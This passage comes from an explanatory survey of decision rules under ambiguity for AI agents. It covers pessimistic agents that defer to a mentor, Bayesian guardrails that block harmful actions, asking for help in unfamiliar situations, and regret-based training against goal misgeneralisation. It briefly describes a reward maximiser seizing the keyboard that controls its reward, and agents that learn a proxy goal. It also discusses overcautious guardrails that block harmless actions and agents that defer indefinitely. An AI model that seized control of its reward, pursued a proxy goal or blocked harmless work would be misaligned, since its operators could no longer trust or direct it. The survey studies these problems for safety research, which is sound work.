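Lim and Park propose choosing the plan by the standard the agent will use once it has the data. For each possible result, the agent finds the worst case over a set of distributions it hasn't ruled out, such as those within a confidence region. It then averages these worst cases, weighted by the probability it assigns to each result. Regret can replace payoffs throughout. The agent never wants to abandon such a plan, but it needs probabilities for what it will observe. Those probabilities don't affect which action is best after a given result, so they matter mainly when the agent is deciding whether to collect the data.

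### Belief sets that factor step by step

Another remedy is to change the belief set. Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maximin over a belief set produces no reversals if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if the agent can combine one distribution's probabilities for the first piece of news with other distributions' probabilities for what follows each piece, and the result is always still in the set. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst case at each step, so the agent can work backwards from the end.

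The belief set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives a formula for a set's rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1. The hull allows every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

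The enlarged set no longer reflects the agent's knowledge that exactly a third of the balls were red. The lowest chance of winning on "black or yellow" drops from 2/3 to 0, while "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement. This removes the reversal, but it also removes the initial preference for "black or yellow" that the belief set was meant to explain.

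Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the announcement is whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed at 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can divide between black and yellow in any proportion. A company that relies on rectangularity therefore has to know which observations its agent will make, and in what order. Knowing this is feasible for a fixed series of tests but hard when the agent decides which logs to read.

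### Robust Markov decision processes

Computer scientists use the same idea for long tasks. A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of situations. In each one the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another situation with some probability. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains the version in which the agent has a belief set for these probabilities. If the set factors by situation and action, the agent can value each situation s by a recursion:

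v(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here a is an action, P is any distribution over next situations s′ that the belief set allows after that action, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The agent starts with any guess for v, applies the formula to every situation, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The recursion accounts for lost options automatically. If deletion destroys the only copy, no later action can restore the files, so v is low in the resulting situation. After archiving, the agent can still delete or restore the files, so v reflects the better of those two options.

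Much of this no longer holds if the set does not factor. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. The best policy may also depend on the whole history of the task, not just the current situation.

Factoring can make the valuation too pessimistic when an unknown fact stays the same throughout. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A sensible agent tries one at random and then keeps to whichever action it has found to be good. With a reward available every second step and γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is about 4.29, whichever action is the good one. The recursion above values the task at 0, because each action might be the bad one on every visit. Even a less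 pessimistic recursion, which considers both actions together and allows random choices, gives only 2.37, because it lets the worst case change between visits and so makes what the agent learned last time useless.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, make a similar distinction in medicine. When a hidden factor affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's next state, the worst cases for each stage combine exactly if the factor is temporary, such as a brief flare of symptoms, but generally not if it persists, as chronic frailty does.

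On the server, a network fault during a transfer is temporary, but whether a backup exists is a persistent fact. A designer can handle this by making what the agent has learned part of the description of the situation, so that "backup confirmed" and "backup unknown" are different situations. This works well for a single conclusive test. But when evidence arrives gradually, the number of situations grows quickly, and keeping the belief set rectangular may again discard what the agent knows.

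### Why rectangular beliefs don't rescue the Hurwicz weight

Rectangularity protects an agent that considers only the worst case or only the best, but Huang and Yu note that it doesn't protect one that averages the two. A small invented example shows why.

An agent needs permission before it can touch a folder, and the chance of getting it tonight is between 0.2 and 0.8. Without permission, its payoff is 0. With permission, it can archive the files for a certain payoff of 4, or delete them for a payoff of 10 if they are unused and 0 if they aren't. The probability that the files are unused is completely unknown. The two uncertainties are separate, so the belief set is rectangular. Let α be 0.7.

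| Plan if permission arrives | Score beforehand | Score once it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 1.52 | 4 |
| Delete | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

The agent plans to delete the files if it gets permission, but once it has permission, it archives them instead. An operator has set its pessimism weight to 0.7, which leaves a weight of 0.3 on the best case. During planning, the best case combines unused files with a 0.8 chance of permission, while the worst case includes only a 0.2 chance of permission. The outcomes after permission therefore get a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in the best case and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 in the worst. This makes the agent's effective pessimism weight for those outcomes 0.14 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.37, during planning, instead of the 0.7 the operator set.

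*Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (Fan, He and Wu, 2025) describes two ways of handling this inconsistency. In one, the agent treats its future selves as separate players and looks for a strategy that none of them will want to change. In the example, the agent would expect to archive and would plan on that basis. The agent can carry out such a strategy, but it need not be the best one by the agent's own standard at any time. Several such strategies may exist, so a designer needs a way to choose among them. In the paper's market model, prices under such a strategy are the same as if investors had one adjusted probability distribution and saw no ambiguity. The adjustment depends on other parameters as well as α, so α can't be read directly from the prices.

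The other approach, recursive α-maxmin, applies the weight at each step and uses the resulting score as the payoff of the step before. Researchers have used it to study asset prices, lifetime saving and decisions in which the agent can't fully observe its situation. It removes the reversals, but the effect of α then depends on how finely the task is divided. Suppose a task pays 10 if a single step succeeds and nothing if it fails, with no known probability. At α = 0.5, the task scores 5. If the agent treats the same task as three such steps that must all succeed, the task scores 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. A coding agent that splits its work into many small commands could therefore be far more pessimistic than one with the same published α that runs a single script.

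### Regret and the options already lost

Minimax regret has another difficulty when an agent makes a series of choices, because regret depends on the menu of available options, which shrinks as the agent acts. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a student who has two days before an exam. The student can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both. The payoffs below are invented but meet their conditions.

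| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play, play | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The student plans to play and then study. On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops studying on both days from the menu, the best payoff for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. The largest regret is now 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again, despite having learned nothing.

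Unlike maximin, minimax regret can't be applied recursively using only the current menu, because plans that are no longer available affect how the remaining ones compare. Halpern and Leung prove that the preference reversals disappear if the agent keeps every forgone plan in the menu and receives no new information. Such an agent judges its present choices against plans it can no longer carry out, so two agents in identical situations may act differently because of their pasts. An AI agent would have to keep the original menu in its log throughout the task.

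Even with a fixed menu, an agent can still abandon its plan when new information arrives. In another version of the exam example, the student plans to play on the first day and then study, but learns after the first day whether the exam is hard or easy. Either way, playing again then looks better than studying. To rule out such reversals, the belief set must also meet a condition similar to rectangularity, but Halpern and Leung say real problems often fail to meet it.

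Weighted regret helps an agent learn, but doesn't guarantee consistency. For example, a coin might have a fixed chance of heads somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Without weights, the agent's range for the chance of heads on the next toss is the same after 100 tosses as before. With weights, after 70 heads in 100 tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is fair has a weight of about 0.0003 relative to the hypothesis that its chance of heads is 0.7, so it has almost no influence on the agent's next choice. But if someone may have replaced the coin, or if a backup system may have changed since its last test, old evidence can make the agent confident about conditions that no longer hold.

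## Safety guarantees for agents that assume the worst

An agent that learns by acting can make an irreversible mistake before it has learned anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion all rate the two actions equally, so none of them helps the agent choose.

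Exploring more doesn't solve the problem either. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in any environment must try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Theorists who want a safety guarantee therefore give the agent extra help, usually a mentor (a person or trusted program that can choose an action on the agent's behalf) or an option known to be safe.

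### Planning over the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that uses maximin over a belief set, with a parameter β between 0 and 1 that controls the size of the set. The agent starts with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, gives each a positive weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does three things:

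1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any model it kept.
3. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Here is an invented version for the server, with the weight of each model in brackets.

| Action | Backup covers the disk (0.90) | Backup misses the disk (0.08) | Payroll needs the folder in place (0.02) |
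|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Leave the files | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If β is below 0.90, the agent considers only the first model and deletes the files. From 0.90 up to 0.98, it also considers the second model and archives the files. At 0.98 and above, it considers all three and leaves the files alone. Raising β adds whole models to the set the agent considers, so its behaviour changes in jumps.

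The agent also has a weighted list of guesses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Suppose it draws the first model and expects the mentor to delete the files, for a value of 0.9. With a margin drawn evenly from 0 to 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, it defers 15 percent of the time if it was going to archive the files and 30 percent if it was going to leave them. A higher β lowers the worst-case value of the agent's own plans, so it defers more often.

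Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's at earning reward, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The proofs assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some fixed positive number. They don't show how long either result takes.

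The guarantee also compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues criticise guarantees of this form because an agent that has ruined the server only has to do as well as a mentor would with a ruined server.

A separate safety result makes up for much of this. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as "the agent deletes the only copy of the payroll records". A program must be able to recognise E from the history within certain limits on time or memory, but the designers don't need to know how to describe it. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action:

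1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior weight of the world-model that is identical to the true model until E happens and gives zero reward forever after that. The proof has three steps.

1. Until E happens, the true model and its doomed twin make the same predictions, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other.
2. Bad luck can lower the weight of both, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is high enough, the twin's weight therefore probably stays above 1 − β, which guarantees it a place in the set.
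3. While the twin is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent takes another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers.

The bound is useful only if β is very close to 1. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.95, the bound (1 − β)/w is 50, so it gives no protection. With the same w, limiting the chance of failure to 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If this raised w to 0.05, a β of 0.9995 would be enough for the same limit.

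The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. Once an administrator has mistakenly deleted the only copy of somebody's work, it no longer covers that kind of accident in general. It still covers narrower events that haven't happened, such as losing the payroll records, but these usually take longer to describe, and the world-models in which they lead to disaster tend to have lower weights.

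### What a safe setting costs

An agent with such a high β might be too timid to be useful. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) said he expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting. He was unsure how useful it would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident was safe. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in a comment on the post, wrote that if β is high enough for people to be confident the agent is safe, the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor.

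Taken literally, that conflicts with the proof that an agent eventually stops deferring for every β below 1, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Ebtekar and Cohen note that, with a very broad prior, an agent's confidence that it will never receive a bad reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. An agent could therefore defer for longer than any operator would wait.

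Cohen and Hutter give some reasons for optimism. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent likely to be real. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. They also prove that the agent can outperform a mentor in a toy case, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. Whatever its β, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

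michaelcohen also argues informally that a much lower β might prevent one especially bad failure. An agent may have two explanations of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximiser that finds the second explanation likely enough would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations in its set expects a low reward from this in the worst case, because the operators would be unhappy. For this purpose, β only has to be high enough to include both.

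Ebtekar and Cohen replace β with a punishment that exists only in the agent's prior, which allows a reward of −L even though true rewards still lie between 0 and 1. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less often as the agent gains experience.

Suppose the agent thinks its best plan will lead to a reward of −L forever with probability p and a reward of 1 otherwise. The plan's expected value is 1 − p(L + 1), so the mentor takes over when p reaches 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 2 percent if L is 99 and 0.2 percent if L is 999. In a familiar situation, a long run of good rewards has made p small, but in a new kind of situation that experience is weak evidence, so p rises again.

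If the true world is among the agent's models, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. That is about 10,000 steps in a million, ignoring constants that may be large. Simple unprecedented events happen only when a mentor causes them. More caution slows learning, at least in the bound, where doubling L roughly quadruples the terms that dominate over long periods. The reward comparison still starts from the agent's current position, so it is open to the same criticism as Cohen and Hutter's.

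Neither of these agents can run on a real computer in its general form, so any practical version would use an approximate predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives margins within which prediction errors don't change the decision to defer. It also gives a counterexample in which preserving those decisions is not enough to avoid the harmful event. Its assumptions have not yet been checked on trained agents.

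### The most alarming plausible theory

A designer can add a check that blocks dangerous actions without changing how the agent plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain their version with a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher.

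The guardrail leaves out the least plausible theories. It ranks theories by their current weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least k times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The paper calls this inclusion threshold α, but it is unrelated to the pessimism weight. A lower threshold keeps more theories, which makes the agent more cautious.

| Theory | Weight | Weight ÷ running total | Chance that deleting does harm |
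|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The backup is a day old | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1% |
| The backup misses this disk | 0.07 | 0.07 | 20% |
| The backup is corrupt | 0.03 | 0.03 | 90% |

The guardrail's estimate of the harm is 1 percent if k is 0.1, 20 percent if k is 0.05 and 90 percent if k is 0.02. The weighted average of all four theories is about 4.4 percent. When k is 0.1, the "worst case" is lower than the average because the guardrail excludes both theories that predict serious harm.

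The main theorem gives a condition for avoiding this mistake. If k is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. The argument is similar to the second step of Cohen and Hutter's proof. With that probability, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, so it stays above k. Because the running total is at most 1, the true theory always passes the test, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as that theory's prediction.

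Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simple gambling task. In each episode, the agent chose repeatedly among ten slot-machine arms, each with a known list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, and the agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings. Each reward also included random noise. If any reward exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the best rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns each. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a rejection level, C.

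| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost no explosions when C was small, many when C was 0.1 |
| Averages over all theories | No explosions when C was small, frequent explosions when it was larger |
| Worst plausible theory, k near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, frequent explosions |
| Worst plausible theory, middling k | Similar to averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions |
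| Worst plausible theory, k near 0 | Blocked almost everything, few explosions and little reward |

Even the guardrail with access to the true probabilities did badly at C = 0.1 because small risks add up. A 10 percent chance of an explosion on each of 25 turns makes at least one explosion about 93 percent likely. A company that limits the risk of each action therefore also has to consider how many actions its agent will take.

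The experiment doesn't show a clear advantage for worst-case estimates over averaging. The true string has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee requires k below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail blocks almost everything. At larger values of k, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly because of the safer arms. When an arm really had a 50 percent chance of exploding, a large k usually produced an estimate that was too low. The task is tiny and artificial, but overcaution may well be a problem elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

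Later proposals apply similar checks to language-based systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that can block an action if it would plausibly do harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This applies worst-case reasoning to the meaning of instructions as well as to facts.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have the guardrail compare the predicted odds of harm with and without the system's output. If the probability of harm is 4 percent with the output and 1 percent if it is withheld, the odds are about four times higher with the output. If the probabilities are 51 percent and 50 percent, the odds are about 1.04 times higher. A disaster that is likely either way therefore has little effect on the guardrail's decision, but it can make the Hurwicz criterion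 ignore the worst case altogether.

They make assumptions about training and prove that it is unlikely to produce a predictor that leaves much more harm than this threshold allows. But they measure harm by what an ideal Bayesian would believe given the same data. If nothing in the data suggests that the backup misses a disk, the predictor can meet the theorem's bound and still approve the deletion.

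### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

These Bayesian guarantees hold only if the true world is on the agent's list, or at least if the agent has a good posterior, and both conditions are hard to meet. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without a list of worlds in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent compares its situation with earlier ones in which it asked the mentor what to do. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

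The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the task gets longer. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some settings where the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the correct action in the others.

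Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. If each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, compared with 100 percent for the mentor.

The mentor's behaviour in this construction has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the standard sense. One version of the assumption limits how many combinations of actions the class can produce and requires that the situations don't cluster too tightly. Another places a stricter limit on the class but lets an adversary choose the situations.

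The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action. Before taking that action, the agent looks back at the unfamiliar situations that made it ask for help and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too far from the current situation, the agent asks again. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how serious each mistake can be. As the time horizon grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

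An agent with work to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to ordinary rewards in Markov decision processes, which can have infinitely many situations, including some the agent can't come back from. They start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for doing its best there. The shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The central step in the proof is to treat leaving the mentor's path as the catastrophe. Each departure can lose at most the reward from all the remaining steps, so if the total chance of departing goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

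These results hold in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps if one number is enough to describe a situation, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. For the 2025 algorithm, the figures are about 32,000 and 530,000. A real agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers to describe, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are then "only barely sublinear". They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

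Another weakness is that the agent must measure distances perfectly. Two folders on a server may have similar names, sizes and dates, while only one has a backup. With a distance measure that leaves out backups, the agent would treat the folder without one as familiar and delete it without asking.

### When nobody is available to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always gives a reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent can follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

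Proofs show that an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, so the agent has to be cautious from the start. They also show that if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because the agent can't find out safely whether acting would help.

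Between these extremes, the algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation and does nothing outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, about 7 for a thousand steps and 14 for a million. Inside the region, the agent acts unless the evidence already shows that acting does harm there. Its average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but slowly if unfamiliar situations are common.

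The agent is in effect optimistic inside the region, because it acts unless even the most favourable estimate consistent with the evidence is negative. This is reasonable because the region's radius limits how much it can lose. An agent on a server could follow the same principle by experimenting freely with files it has copied and leaving other files alone.

### Set size compared with the Hurwicz weight

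Each design has at least one number that makes the agent more or less cautious.

| Source | What the number controls | More cautious when | Main cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Share of belief the models must cover (β) | higher | The agent defers for longer |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Size of the imagined punishment (L) | higher | The agent learns more slowly |
| Bengio and colleagues | Weight a theory needs to count (k) | lower | The guardrail blocks harmless actions |
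| Plaut and colleagues | Distance at which the agent asks | lower | The mentor answers more questions |
| Liaw and Plaut | Radius of the trusted region | lower | The agent misses more gains |

None of these numbers is a weight on the best case. Liaw and Plaut's agent uses favourable estimates, but only where the possible loss is limited. In the first server table of this section, Cohen and Hutter's agent, with β at 0.99, considers all three models and leaves the files alone. But an agent that used the Hurwicz criterion over the same models, with a pessimism weight of 0.6, would score deleting at 0.36, archiving at 0.32 and leaving the files at 0.30. It would therefore delete them, even though deletion has a value of zero under one of its models.

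Cohen and Hutter's safety proof therefore fails for any α below 1, because it assumes that a worst case of 0 is enough to rule out an action. The imagined punishment from Ebtekar and Cohen can repair it. Suppose the doomed twin gives a reward of −L forever, and the agent defers whenever no option scores at least 0. While the twin is in the set, an action that causes E has a best case of at most 1 and a worst case of −L. As shown earlier, the agent accepts a worst-case loss of at most (1 − α)/α for each unit of best-case gain, so it never takes the action if L is above that limit, which is 9 when α is 0.1. The argument that the twin probably stays in the set is unchanged.

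An agent with a moderate α can therefore keep the same safety guarantee if the punishment is large enough, though this doesn't show that it would keep the guarantees about reward. The protection comes from including the right model in the belief set and making the catastrophe bad enough. Once both conditions hold, an outsider can learn very little about safety from a published α. Kosoy's reduction, which turns any Hurwicz choice into a maximin choice over a different belief set, is another reason to examine the belief set before α.

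β and k have a real advantage over α, because theorems connect them to a probability of failure. No such theorem applies to α alone. But the connection depends on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows. An agent with β = 0.999 doesn't have a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and if the true model isn't on its list, the theorem doesn't apply at all. An auditor would need to see the list of models and their weights, much as someone checking α needs to see the states and payoffs.

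The effect of these parameters also depends on how the programmer divides up the models. In the guardrail example with k at 0.05, the theory that the backup misses this disk is included, and the estimated risk is 20 percent. If the programmer splits that theory into seven versions, one for each possible cause, each has a weight of only 0.01 and fails the test. The estimate drops to 1 percent, although the evidence hasn't changed. With β, splitting can have the opposite effect. Suppose β is 0.95 and the programmer splits the second model in the earlier table into ten copies with weights of 0.008. The payroll model then ranks second and enters the set, so the agent leaves the files alone instead of archiving them.

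The distance threshold may be the easiest of these numbers for an outsider to check. An agent can record which approved case it relied on and how far the new case was from it, and an administrator can then judge whether the two folders were really alike without knowing the agent's probabilities. However, the administrator can check this only after the agent has acted, which is too late to recover a folder if the deletion was irreversible, although the record can still help improve the distance measure for later folders.

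## Training experiments with regret and worst-case objectives

The agents behind the safety guarantees use a rule to compare their options each time they act. Most trained agents instead use a neural network that has already been trained to turn observations into actions. Designers can still use maximin or minimax regret, but they apply it during training to choose between policies, which are complete ways of behaving.

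An agent that applies minimax regret when it acts on the server lists its options for a folder and calculates the regret of each. A designer who trains with minimax regret instead simulates many servers and adjusts the network to make its largest shortfall on any of them as small as possible. The trained agent then deletes or archives folders without calculating regret, and its operator has no weight to adjust. Any caution it has comes from the simulated servers and the quantity that training minimised.

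### An adversary that looks for regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers often train it on many variants of an environment, called levels, and its total reward on a level is its return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) considers how to pick training levels when nobody knows which ones the agent will meet later. It matches the usual methods to rules in Milnor's table. Sampling levels uniformly at random, known as domain randomisation, corresponds to the Laplace rule. Training against an adversary that builds levels to minimise the agent's return corresponds to maximin. The paper proposes an adversary that maximises the agent's regret instead.

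Measuring regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues therefore trained a second agent on the same levels and estimated regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. The adversary and the second agent are rewarded for making this difference large, and the first agent for making it small. If the adversary builds a maze with no route to the goal, both agents fail and the difference is zero, so the adversary gets no reward. Because quicker solutions have higher returns, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the second agent solves and the first doesn't. The mazes get harder as the first agent improves.

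If both sides reach an equilibrium, the first agent follows a minimax regret policy, but training may never reach one. In maze tests, regret training did better than the alternatives but still failed in most trials. On a hand-built labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, agents trained on regret reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for worst-case training and none for training on random levels. On a harder maze, agents trained on regret succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none. In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limits on its strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

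### When an agent learns the wrong goal

These experiments tested whether agents stay competent in new places, but a competent agent can still pursue the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a proxy goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training levels, but to very different behaviour in some new ones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the trained agent keeps its abilities in the new levels but acts as if it were pursuing the proxy. For example, an agent meant to delete unused folders from a server might learn to delete old ones, because the old folders in training were almost always unused.

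A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. In non-distinguishing levels, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal, so training there can't correct the agent. Let p be the share of distinguishing levels in training and q the larger share after deployment. (The paper writes α for p, but this α is unrelated to the pessimism weight.) Let V(π, D) be the average true return of policy π on levels drawn from a distribution D, on a scale from 0 to 1.

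The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If p ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is ideal for the proxy goal after deployment and for which

V(π, training) ≥ (best possible in training) − ε,

V(π, deployment) < (best possible in deployment) − qC.

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most p. If p is 1 percent, training that stops within 5 percent of the optimum may stop at this policy. If C is 0.9 and every level after deployment is distinguishing, the agent then loses more than 0.9 on average.

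The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the largest regret of π over all levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for every distribution D over those levels

V(π, D) ≥ (best possible on D) − ε.

This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the minimax regret is zero. The regret of π is then at most ε in every level, however rare that level was in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every distribution is a minimax regret policy to within ε.

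The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of minimax regret. Getting within ε of the best return in every level is much harder than getting within ε on average, and the theorem doesn't show that training can do it. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training may end with the wrong goal. Experiments are needed to measure how often minimax regret training achieves its bound and how often ordinary training ends with the wrong goal.

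### Three tasks for a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks in which a simulated mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in that corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
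| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with zero and 100 percent for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared three training methods:

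- **Domain randomisation** trains on fresh levels from the generator. This is the ordinary method.
- **Prioritised level replay** draws levels from the same generator, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains only on the stored ones.
- **ACCEL** also makes edited copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall. In the main experiments, an edit could never turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

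Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible return. One estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved on a given level. The other, called an oracle, used a program written for the purpose to calculate the true maximum.

Below the shares in the last column, agents trained by domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels but went to the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. The regret-based methods still worked at lower shares. With the cheese in the corner, all of them passed at 1 percent, and some passed at much lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. The stored levels show why, since in most cases the adversary picked distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them.

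On the dish task, even after 1,500 million training steps, domain randomisation was less robust than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The 10 and 1 percent thresholds depend on details of the tasks. In the dish task, the agent's input listed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input listed each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares of unusual cases. A 10 percent share may therefore not be safe for training other agents.

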